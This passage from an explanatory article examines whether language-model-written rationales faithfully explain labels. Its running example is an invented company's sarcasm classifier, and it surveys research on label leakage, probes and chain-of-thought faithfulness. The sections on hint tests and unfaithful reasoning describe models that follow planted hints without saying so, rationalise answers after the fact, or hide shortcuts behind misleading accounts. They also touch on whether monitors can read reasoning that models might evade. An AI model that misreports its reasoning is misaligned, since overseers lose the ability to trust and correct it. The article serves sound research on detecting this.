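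Deleting the verdict from each analysis does not fully solve the problem, because words like "fed up" still imply the verdict. *RORA* (2024) describes a more thorough method, which looks for words that give away the answer, creates extra training examples with edited rationales, and trains an evaluator not to rely on those words. Reasons can still help without giving away the answer. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), statements of background knowledge designed to exclude such hints improved a model's answers.

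### Swapping the analyses

A more direct way to test the reasons is to replace each post's analysis with that of a different post with the same verdict. This keeps the verdict and general style but removes the details about the particular post. The company then trains and tests a new classifier on these mismatched pairs, since one trained only on matching pairs might do badly merely because mismatched ones are unfamiliar. If accuracy stays at 85 per cent, the details were contributing nothing to it.

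If the classifier uses hidden states, the company has to join each post to another post's analysis and run the whole sequence through the model again. It can't just swap the saved vectors, because the state at the end of an analysis can also contain information from the original post, and that information would be swapped too.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) reports a looser version of this test that didn't involve training a classifier. The researchers put six solved examples with explanations into a prompt and measured how well four language models answered new questions from six datasets. Shuffling the explanations among examples from the same dataset lowered average accuracy by 4 to 10 points, depending on who or what had written them. Using explanations from a different dataset lowered it by 7.5 points. The baseline used examples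 chosen for high scores on a faithfulness test, so part of the loss may come from the choice of examples. The researchers also didn't match answers when they shuffled, so an explanation could contradict the answer printed beside it.

Their results on SNARKS, a task of picking the sarcastic sentence from two nearly identical ones, are especially relevant to the company. Accuracy averaged 58.7 per cent when the examples had no explanations and 81.6 per cent when they had matching explanations by o3-mini, an OpenAI model. With the explanations shuffled, accuracy was still about 75.5 per cent, so roughly three quarters of the gain remained. It was 75.2 per cent when the models were given no examples and told to reason step by step. Perhaps the shuffled explanations helped mainly by prompting the models to write out their own reasoning.

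The study also compared how much explanations improved accuracy with how faithful they were. When the models wrote their own explanations of the examples, choosing the ones that did worst on one faithfulness test raised accuracy on SNARKS by 10.9 points compared with choosing at random. But across all six datasets, it lowered accuracy by about four points. An explanation's usefulness is therefore an unreliable guide to its faithfulness, at least as this test measures it.

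Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) went further in *Regularization Through Reasoning* by replacing explanations with meaningless text. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to rate conversations for qualities such as naturalness. They trained one version to produce only the score and another to produce the score and an explanation, so the explanations were training targets rather than inputs. On conversations rated by experts, training on explanations reduced the mean squared error for naturalness from 0.0175 to 0.0117.

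Random words drawn from all the explanations also gave better results than scores alone, though not as good as real explanations. Random dictionary words helped little and sometimes made results slightly worse. Some of the benefit evidently required suitable vocabulary but no reasoning. Words drawn only from explanations of the same score worked better than words drawn from all explanations, probably because they hint at the score. Cutting the real explanations to their first 25 to 50 words made results only slightly worse, and those openings tended to contain an overall assessment close to a verdict.

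### Counting words and measuring length

The company can also train a logistic regression on only the word counts of the analyses. If this is as accurate as the classifier that uses hidden states, the states add nothing useful to the words. The regression's weights show which words matter, and if "complaint" has the largest weight, the regression is mostly using the verdict.

*Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (Jeong, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers that identify eight kinds of step in written mathematical reasoning, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 71.8 per cent using only the step's position in the text, 84.9 using word counts and 93.7 using averaged hidden states. Word counts alone thus achieved about four fifths of the hidden states' improvement over chance. The hidden states did contain further information, since they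 still gave 91.9 per cent on steps that included words typical of a different kind of step. Part of their advantage may come from the preceding text, which affects hidden states but not a count of the step's own words.

In a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared word counts with probes and with GPT-5.2 reading the text. One task was to predict whether a model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Longer texts were more likely to be near their end, so a classifier could do fairly well by measuring length. To prevent this, the researchers balanced the two classes within each 500-token band of length. The company could do the same with its analyses, testing on equal numbers of complaints and praise at each length.

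Shortcuts often fail on new material, so a test on posts from another source is also a useful control. In another task from Ivanova and colleagues, classifiers had to tell whether a professor's opinion in the prompt had swayed the model's answer. The researchers multiplied the share of positive cases caught by the share of negative cases correctly rejected, so random guessing scores 0.25. A classifier using word counts scored 0.65 on familiar kinds of question and 0.40 on questions about everyday physics.

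### Label leakage

A verdict in an analysis is not label leakage if the model can produce it in real use. Some researchers use the term more broadly, for any explanation that gives away the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate that human explanations do this about 85 per cent of the time in one dataset and 97 per cent in another, and they don't regard it as a fault. They split explanations by whether a model can recover the answer from the explanation alone, measure how much explanations help in each group, and average the two results so that the large group that gives away the answer doesn't dominate the score.

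Leakage in the narrower sense means that the features contain information that will be missing when the classifier is used. For example, *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) reports that some case descriptions in two widely used legal datasets named the statute that a classifier was supposed to predict. A description written before the case reached court would contain only the facts. The study tried to remove the leak by masking every number in the descriptions.

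Generated analyses can leak in the same way if the model is given the correct label while writing them, as Gemini was in the dementia study. In the invented example, every verdict in the training set would then be right, and the classifier would learn to copy the verdicts. On new posts, the model has no label and its verdicts are right 80 per cent of the time, so the classifier would also score 80 per cent. The classifier in the table scores four points higher because it was trained on the posts and on verdicts written without the label, and so learned when to overrule the model.

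A search for label words catches only the most obvious cases. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) studied classifiers trained on texts and human annotators' explanations. The classifiers did best when they also received human explanations at test time, which a deployed system would not have. Yet only 5.6 per cent of the experts' test explanations and 8 per cent of the novices' contained a word that referred to the label. Someone who has already chosen a label tends to pick out the details that support it, and a classifier can learn from that selection.

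Showing the model the label may matter less when it would have chosen the same one anyway. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), explanations written with and without the correct label were about 92 per cent similar by two automatic measures. But the comparison left out cases where the model chose the wrong label without help, and there the correct label would have changed the conclusion it had to argue for. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that explanations written to fit a wrong label became redundant, chaotic and mistaken. A correct label that differs from the one the model would have chosen could produce similar flaws, which would give a classifier another clue unavailable in real use.

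Information can also leak when the data is split into training and test sets. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) cites research that cut up and duplicated posts before the split, which could put pieces of the same post in both sets. It warns that an altered copy can differ enough from its source that a check for similar wording misses it. The check could miss two analyses of one post just as easily, which is another reason to keep them in the same set.

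### What a probe can read and what a model uses

An accurate classifier shows that its feature vectors contain information about the labels. When the vectors are hidden states, this doesn't show that the language model uses that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, cautions that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that the rest of the model ignores. The classifier can also succeed by memorising individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, in which researchers assign a random label to each word and see whether the classifier can learn those labels too.

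With final-token pooling, if the analysis ends with its verdict, the model computes the last token's state after it has chosen the verdict, so that state cannot have influenced the choice. A probe might predict "sarcastic" from it perfectly even if the verdict depended only on the word "deleted".

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to change its internal state and see whether its answer changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with Gemma 2 9B, which had to judge factual statements as true or false under an instruction to answer wrongly. They split each hidden state *h* at the end of the prompt into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates a state as a sum of a few features chosen from a large set:

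*h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ  and  probe score *w*·*h* ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ(*w*·*d*ᵢ)

Here *f*ᵢ is the strength of a feature, *d*ᵢ is its direction and *w* is the probe's list of weights. The probe responds most to features for which *w*·*d*ᵢ is large, whether positive or negative. The researchers ranked the features' effects on the model by how much a small change in each *f*ᵢ would alter the difference between the scores for "True" and "False". The probe's top 100 features and the model's top 100 had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

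They then removed features by subtracting *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ from the state and let the model continue. Removing 16 features that were on both lists reversed the model's answer on 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 reversed it on 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe reversed 6 per cent of answers, and removing random features reversed 1 per cent. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing shared features then reversed 12.2 per cent of answers, and removing probe-only features reversed 8.5 per cent. The features that the probe weighted most heavily had some influence on the model, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features influenced it most.

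A probe may also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found states that affected the answer although a probe could recover little of the count from them. At a later stage, it found states from which a probe could read the count, although changing them no longer affected the answer. Even if the company's probe fails to find sarcasm in a state, the model may still be using it.

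### Features with names

Named features are easier to inspect than the numbers in a hidden state, because a weight on the 2,000th number doesn't show what the classifier has learned. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write ten yes-or-no questions for each task and answer them for every text. They trained a logistic regression on the answers alone, then showed Haiku the classifier's errors and had it revise its questions.

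These features were less accurate than the model's own direct labels on news topics (81.3 per cent against 89.7), but more accurate on seven emotions (41.0 against 38.7) and credit risk (69.0 against 50.7). The difference on emotions is small for test sets of about 100 items. The difference on credit risk arose mainly because the model, when asked directly, called about four in five applicants risky. One of the credit questions was whether an applicant's revolving debt exceeded a fixed threshold, which a loan officer can check against the credit report.

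Suppose the company uses two such features, "the praise is sarcastic" with a weight of 1.8 and "the author reports lost data" with a weight of 1.2, and a constant of −1.0. If the model answers yes to both for the photo post, then

score = 1.8 + 1.2 − 1.0 = 2.0  and  *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−2.0)) ≈ 0.88

We can see which answers the classifier uses, and that it gives more weight to the answer about sarcasm than to the one about lost data. But those answers come from the model, which may answer "sarcastic" whenever a post contains "deleted". The cheerful tester's post would then get the same 0.88. Butler and colleagues warn that the accuracy of the features needs to be checked separately from the accuracy of the final labels. The company could have people answer the same questions for a few hundred posts and compare their answers with the model's, though for sarcasm it has no equivalent of the credit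 report.

When a program computes the scores, staff can read its code and see exactly what it counts. In *Long Text to Predictive Features* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote code that computes features from long texts, so no language model runs when the system is in use. Staff still have to judge whether a feature that counts "thanks" near "deleted" should be labeled sarcasm.

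### Many explanations for the same labels

Even with accurate, named features, several explanations may fit the labels equally well. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, shows this with 10,000 simulated credit scores computed from a known formula:

score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilisation

The four inputs vary independently and evenly over fixed ranges, so the average size of each input's effect is its weight times a quarter of its range. History, for example, has a weight of 2.5 and runs from 0 to 50, so its average effect is 2.5 × 50 / 4 = 31.25. Li trained five kinds of model that all predicted the scores with low error, then used SHAP, a standard method, to estimate how much each input affected their predictions. The estimates for history ranged from 27.7 to 35.4. In the formula, utilisation has a slightly larger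 average effect than delinquencies (25 against 24), but the estimates for two of the models reversed that order.

These differences are modest, and the data are numbers in a table, not text. But the example is unusually easy, because the true relationship is a simple sum and the inputs are unrelated. Li argues that with limited observations, we cannot tell from the data alone which explanation is right, and recommends keeping a set of good explanations instead of one. Li also argues that explanations closer to the true pattern in the data improve predictions. Accuracy is therefore some evidence for an explanation, but it is equally good evidence for a rival that predicts as well.

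The company's two candidate explanations are that the annotators responded to sarcasm or to lost data. If the two nearly always occur together in its posts, a classifier based on either will score about the same, and collecting more posts of the same kind will help only slowly. The company needs posts that contain only one of them, such as sarcastic remarks about the colour of a button or sincere thanks for an update that cleared out old photos. The classifier's labels for these posts would indicate which cue it follows. The annotators might follow the other cue, so the company would need new labels from them to check.

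## Influences that the written reasoning leaves out

New labels would show what the annotators respond to, but the process claim is about why the language model called the photo post a complaint. The generated analysis gives sarcasm as the reason. Since 2023, researchers have been testing how well such reasons match what determined the answer, mostly using chain-of-thought reasoning on multiple-choice questions. This reasoning resembles a generated analysis because the model writes out reasons and then picks one of a few options.

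### Plausible, faithful and correct

Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasons match the model's real ones. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, who can judge it without knowing anything about the model. Whether the label is correct is independent of both and depends on what the author meant and what the company counts as a complaint.

In the table, one model labels every post that contains "deleted" a complaint, and another looks for a clash between tone and events.

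| Post | What decided the label | Analysis | Plausible | Faithful | Label correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo post, annoyed author | "deleted" | "Great" is sarcastic, so this is a complaint | Yes | No | Yes |
| Photo post, annoyed author | "deleted" | The post contains "deleted", so this is a complaint | No | Yes | Yes |
| Photo post, cheerful tester | The clash | "Great" is sarcastic, so this is a complaint | Yes | Yes | No |
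| "Finally deleted the old app, this one is all I need" | "deleted" | "Finally" shows long frustration, so this is a complaint | To a hurried reader | No | No |

The case in the first row is the hardest to catch because the label is right and a person might give the same reason. A reader would probably reject the analysis in the second row, although it is the accurate one.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define faithfulness more exactly. A faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they led to the answer, but it need not report every internal computation. They break this down into four criteria:

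- causal relevance: altering a step, for instance by negating it, would alter the answer
- causal dependence: the answer results from the stated reasons, not from an ulterior one
- completeness: no critical factor is missing
- soundness: the steps meet accepted standards, such as those of logic

Soundness fits badly with the other three criteria, because a model can reason wrongly and still report its reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that soundness isn't strictly required, but then call all four criteria jointly necessary. Only the first three are necessary for the process claim.

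### How a hint test works

Nobody can look up the true reasons for a model's answer. To check the stated ones, a researcher needs a case in which at least one cause is known, and the hint test creates such a case by adding a cause to the prompt. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test as follows:

1. Ask the model a question with four options, and save its answer.
2. Choose one of the three wrong options at random as the target. Ask the question again with a hint that points to the target, such as a statement that an expert Stanford professor believes it is the answer.
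3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed and the new answer is the target.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

acknowledgement rate = kept cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all kept cases

Most papers call this the faithfulness rate, although it covers only one way of being unfaithful.

Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 35,856 hinted runs. The five kinds of hint that add text to the prompt yielded 10,276 usable cases. Some of these answers might have changed without the hint, because even greedy decoding can vary between runs, and Young ran each question only once without a hint. If a plain rerun changed 6 per cent of answers, spread evenly over the other three options, 2 per cent of answers would move to the hinted option by chance. The hints moved between 20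 and 45 per cent of answers, depending on the model, so chance changes of that size would explain only a small part of the effect.

### Acknowledgement rates since 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position when it was wrong. According to Barez and colleagues, biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a set of tasks, and the models never mentioned the position in their explanations but gave other reasons for the wrong answer. A blog post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes the study as a rejection of the simple picture in which the question leads to the reasoning, which leads to the answer. Something that the written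 reasoning didn't mention must have influenced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before they answer, adding six kinds of hint to exam questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

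Young found higher rates in 2026. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the 12 models averaged 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3 and 81.0.

DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8 per cent this time, compared with 39 per cent in the Anthropic study. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and the judge counted more as an acknowledgement. The rate therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, so neither figure can be assumed to hold for the company's analyses.

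The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. The models acknowledged a leaked answer key in 79.4 per cent of cases, but when the hint was a claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation, they acknowledged it in only 35.5 per cent. Young also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. This suggests that the reasoning about the photo post may leave out the influence of "deleted", because the word resembles a helpful hint. It is an ordinary part of the text and usually points to the right label, so the model has no obvious reason to remark on it.

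Where the researcher looks for the acknowledgement also matters. Reasoning models first write thinking tokens, which many services hide, and then an answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) searched both for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized", in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
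|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, used such words in 93 per cent of its thinking texts and in none of its answers. The search was crude, because the list included "source" and "evaluation", which can occur for other reasons, and the thinking texts are usually much longer than the answers. Still, when the company asks a reasoning model to analyse a post, the analysis is in the answer. If the company saves only the answer, it discards the thinking text, where most of the acknowledgements appeared.

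### How the judge changes the rate

Step 4 of the test requires someone to decide what counts as an acknowledgement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A list of 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of them. A two-stage method, which used the patterns first and then took a vote of three language models on the cases without a match, found one in 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 found one in 69.7 per cent. The table compares the last two methods.

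| Hint | Patterns, then a vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| A leaked answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The gap is widest for the professor's opinion. Of those 2,034 cases, the two methods agreed on 1,149. In 883, only the two-stage method found an acknowledgement, and in two, only Sonnet did. They agreed 56.5 per cent of the time, but two judges with these rates would often agree by chance:

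chance agreement = 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461 ≈ 0.537  
κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

Cohen's κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so on these cases the second judge provides almost no confirmation of the first.

The methods disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the reasoning mentions that a professor favours B, works through the problem and settles on B. A text pattern counts the mention of this hint. Sonnet had instructions to check whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and might classify it as not depending on it. Both measures are reasonable, but they rank the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 with the two-stage method and seventh with Sonnet.

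Young had no human labels to settle the matter. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also ran a hint test and did check their judge, a smaller open-weight model, against their own annotations. The judge agreed with the annotations 80 per cent of the time, but only 36 per cent of the acknowledgements it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. Overall agreement can be high when acknowledgements are rare, because a judge that nearly always answers "no" will usually be right.

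Seventeen per cent of the changed answers lacked an acknowledgement even under the most generous of Young's three methods, so the omissions are real, although their frequency is uncertain.

### Changing the stated reasons

Hint tests start from a cause that the researcher has added. A counterfactual test starts from the reasons that the model wrote. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on consistency in language models, describe one version. The researcher takes the factors that the reasoning presents as decisive, edits the prompt to change them, and runs the model again. The score is

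φ = 1[the reasoning explains the difference between the two cases] − 1

where the bracketed term is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. So φ is 0 for consistent behaviour and −1 for a contradiction.

Suppose a prompt describes a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm but wrongly gives its perimeter as 32 cm. The model writes that the hypotenuse is 13, adds up the sides and answers 32. According to this reasoning, the answer depends on the lengths of the sides. If a researcher changes only the legs, to 9 and 12 cm, the hypotenuse becomes 15 and the answer should be 36. If the model still answers 32, the sides did not determine its answer.

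The test works on ordinary prompts and doesn't require the researcher to guess a hidden influence in advance, but it can miss such an influence. A model might respond correctly to every factor it mentioned while also being influenced by one it left out. Passing the test is therefore evidence that the mentioned factors affect the model's answer, but it doesn't show that the model mentioned every factor that does.

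### Through the reasoning or around it

It is also possible to ask by what route information reaches the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the written reasoning and *A* for the answer. In faithful reasoning, what matters in the prompt passes through the reasoning (*P* → *C* → *A*). In a shortcut, it goes directly from prompt to answer (*P* → *A*). They set three conditions:

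- sufficiency: *H*(*A* | *C*) is low, which means that someone who has only the reasoning can predict the answer with little uncertainty
- completeness: *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0, which means that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the reasoning is known
- necessity: changing *C* changes *A*

For an analysis of a post, *C* has to stop before the verdict. Otherwise *C* contains *A*, and the first two conditions hold trivially.

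To measure the routes, Jia and colleagues block attention. They stop the answer from attending to the prompt, then separately stop it from attending to the reasoning, and record how far the model's probabilities move. The distance between distributions *p* and *q* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*):

shortcut measure = *D*(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *C*))  
necessity measure = *D*(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*))

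Suppose the model gives "complaint" a probability of 0.95 when it can use both the photo post and the reasons, 0.90 when it can use only the reasons, and 0.50 when it can use only the post. The shortcut measure is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.02. The necessity measure, which compares 0.95 with 0.50 in the same way, is about 0.49. Nearly all the information would have passed through the reasons. If the probability were instead 0.50 with only the reasons and 0.90 with only the post, the model would have settled on its verdict from the post, and the reasons would have made little difference.

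These measures are less reliable than the example suggests. Jia and colleagues tested them on two models whose acknowledgement rates in a hint test were 89.4 per cent (Qwen3-8B) and 54.3 per cent (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B). The necessity measure ranked the two in the wrong order. In another experiment, the shortcut measure depended heavily on how certain the model was of its answer. They therefore prefer a gradient-based measure, which adds up how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token's vector and calculates the shares that fall on the prompt and on the reasoning. This measure ranked the two models correctly, and so did a test of sufficiency. But with only two models, an uninformative measure would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The ranking used for comparison also came from another hint test, so it is subject to the same uncertainty about judges.

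Researchers also edit the reasoning itself. Barez and colleagues describe a model whose reasoning about the square root of 144 included the step 144 = 12 × 12. When that step was deleted, the model still answered 12. The step evidently wasn't needed, but it may have been one of several routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own. An edited text may also be so unlike what the model would write that the model's response to it is little evidence of how the model normally behaves.

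### Steps that look important

Someone who reads an analysis usually also forms a view of which sentence did the work. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text supports such a view. They had small Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems and split each solution into steps. At each step, they let the model finish the solution 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as the original. The importance of a step *a* that follows the text *s* is the change it makes to that share:

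importance = P(same final answer | *s*, *a*) − P(same final answer | *s*)

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model checked for a mistake twice, and the sentences introducing the two checks are almost interchangeable. The first check was for an error in how it had set up the problem, and the probability of its eventual answer did not change. The second check found a wrong sign in the coordinates of one point, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

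Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95 per cent sure that it changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Fewer than one step in 40 qualified. They then asked language models to find these steps from the text. The best untrained judge scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Judges they trained for the task did better, mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5 per cent of steps that these judges ranked highest, 55 to 60 per cent were consequential in wrong solutions (the achievable maximum was about 61 per cent) and 8 to 16 per cent in correct solutions (the maximum was 72 per cent).

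The readers in this study were language models, and people might do better. The measure can also give a logically indispensable step a score of zero, because the model was certain to write that step or an equivalent one anyway. The score shows where the outcome was still open, which is narrower than what most people mean by importance.

In another of the study's experiments, which is closer to text classification, a model read 100 personal stories and judged whether the author had behaved wrongly. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its responses contained at least one reasoning step that appreciably changed the verdict. With a hint that favoured the author, the model sided with the hint 95 per cent of the time. It still wrote out its reasons, but only 15 per cent of responses contained such a step. In the rest, any step that mentioned the hint also had little individual effect on the verdict.

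### The argument against reasoning as explanation

Barez and colleagues draw on much of this work for a general conclusion. Their argument can be set out in four lines:

1. A text explains a model's answer only if it is faithful.
2. Chains of thought are often unfaithful.
3. An unfaithful chain of thought can look just like a faithful one.
4. So a chain of thought is not enough to explain an answer unless some further test supports it.

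One objection to the first premise is that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A model might reach a diagnosis by matching a patient to similar cases in its training data, and then justify it from textbook medicine. A doctor could use the justification to check the diagnosis, but would be relying on the medicine, which belongs to the factual claim, and would learn nothing about how the model tends to go wrong. Another objection is that people rationalise too. Barez and colleagues reply that we can check people's accounts in critical matters against documents and other evidence, and that we may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person.

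They distinguish three ways the second premise can fail. In rationalisation, an outside influence determines the answer and the model writes an argument for it. When a prompt for a trigonometry problem included the hint that the answer was 4, a model invented arithmetic that led to 4, and an analysis of its internal states indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint. In silent correction, a model writes that a hypotenuse is 16 and a few lines later uses the right value, 13, without comment. In a latent shortcut, the model uses a method that it doesn't mention in the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. When asked how it had done the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

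*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models on standard questions without hints, which are artificial and might cause the unfaithful reasoning they are meant to reveal. It looks for inconsistencies, such as a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different line of reasoning each time. Models trained to reason did better than others but were not entirely faithful.

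The third premise holds only for some failures. A careful reader can notice a silent correction because the text contradicts itself. A shortcut such as the lookup table leaves no trace in a coherent text, so finding it requires access to the model's internals. The conclusion still follows, because if some unfaithful texts are indistinguishable from faithful ones, reading alone cannot establish that any particular text is faithful.

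Barez and colleagues also looked at 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and judged that 217 relied on the reasoning as a true account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did. They used GPT-4o to sort most of the papers, so the totals are approximate.

### Two replies

Zaman and Srivastava object to calling written reasoning unfaithful just because it omits a hint. Any short text about a computation spread over billions of parameters has to leave things out, so the omission may show only that the text is incomplete. The rest of the text could still describe reasoning that the model used.

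They tested this on reasoning that a hint test had classed as unfaithful. When they replaced the whole text with three dots, the model's answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent with one small Llama model. In those cases, the model had been using its reasoning. They also separated the two routes by which a hint can act. With *p* for the probability of the hinted answer, *x* and *c* for the original question and reasoning, and *x*ₕ and *c*ₕ for the versions with the hint:

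direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)  
indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

The indirect effect was measured by giving the model the question without the hint, along with the reasoning it had written when the hint was present. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reasoning made the hinted answer more probable on every task with all three small models, although it never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer rather than only justifying a decision already made.

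Written reasoning can affect a model's answer without fully explaining it. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided case for option B, and that case makes B more probable, the reasoning has affected the answer, but a reader won't learn about the professor from it. Zaman and Srivastava call this incompleteness, while under the criteria of Barez and colleagues, reasoning that omits a critical factor is unfaithful. Much of the dispute is about terminology, and on either view the reader lacks the fact that would most change their opinion of the answer.

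Another of their experiments tested whether a model would mention the hint if given more attempts. With the professor's opinion, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it came close to 0.9 for one small Gemma model, but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. For hints in metadata or visual marks, extra attempts helped these models very little. Even a probability near 0.9 over 16 attempts can come from a low probability per attempt. If each attempt had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. Someone who generates one analysis per post would then have only a 13 per cent chance of seeing the hint mentioned in it.

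The other reply is that written reasoning can be useful without containing every influence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that it is enough for the reasoning to contain what developers need to monitor a model. METR compares the reasoning to a scratchpad, which a model uses for work that needs planning or memory. Emmons and colleagues argue in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that if a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the writing has to contain steps that the answer depends on, and a monitor can read them.

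This is a good reason to expect more from reasoning about a long proof or an elaborate plan, but it is a much weaker reason in the company's case. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), cites an analysis of 20 benchmarks in which written reasoning brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and small or negative ones elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also found mostly small gains in text classification, with sarcasm a partial exception. If a model labels a post almost as well without writing anything, it doesn't need the reasons it writes, and the label may already be determined before the writing begins.

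Neither reply defends treating written reasoning as an accurate account of how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava state that they don't claim all reasoning is faithful, and Barez and colleagues want people to keep using it for communication and monitoring. A chain of thought still needs support from some other test before it counts as an explanation. But some written reasoning affects the answer, and in difficult tasks much of it may have to, so the evidence doesn't support the broader view that it has no effect.

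### "Great" or "deleted"

The analysis of the photo post cites sarcasm, but the model may have responded to the word "deleted". To find out, the company can edit the post and have the model write a new analysis and verdict each time. The edits have to separate the two explanations. Changing "deleted" to "rescued" would not, because it removes the word and the clash together, and both explanations then predict praise. These edits keep one and remove the other:

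| Edited post | Verdict if the clash decides | Verdict if "deleted" decides |
|---|---|---|
| "Great, the update wiped my photos again" | Complaint | Praise |
| "Great, the update deleted my duplicate photos, just as I asked" | Praise | Complaint |

If the verdicts match the middle column, the company can rule out the simple rule about "deleted". It can't yet conclude that sarcasm determined the verdicts, because a model that ignored "Great" and responded only to the loss of photos would give the same two. To test for sarcasm, the company needs sarcastic posts in which nobody loses anything, like the remarks about the colour of a button.

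If the verdicts match the right-hand column, the new analysis of the second post is worth reading, because it may again describe "Great" as sarcastic even though the author is plainly pleased. The word "deleted" would then have produced both the reading of the tone and the verdict. Blocking the reasons, or replacing them with dots, might still change the verdict, since the model could be relying on its own sentence about sarcasm. But even if that sentence contributed to the verdict, it would not help predict which posts the model will get wrong.

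One pair of edits is too few to decide between the explanations. "Wiped" may have associations of its own, and any new wording can change a borderline verdict. The company would need to test several substitutes for "deleted" across a few hundred posts, and also make neutral edits to measure how often the verdict changes when nothing relevant has changed.

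## Answers settled before the reasoning is written

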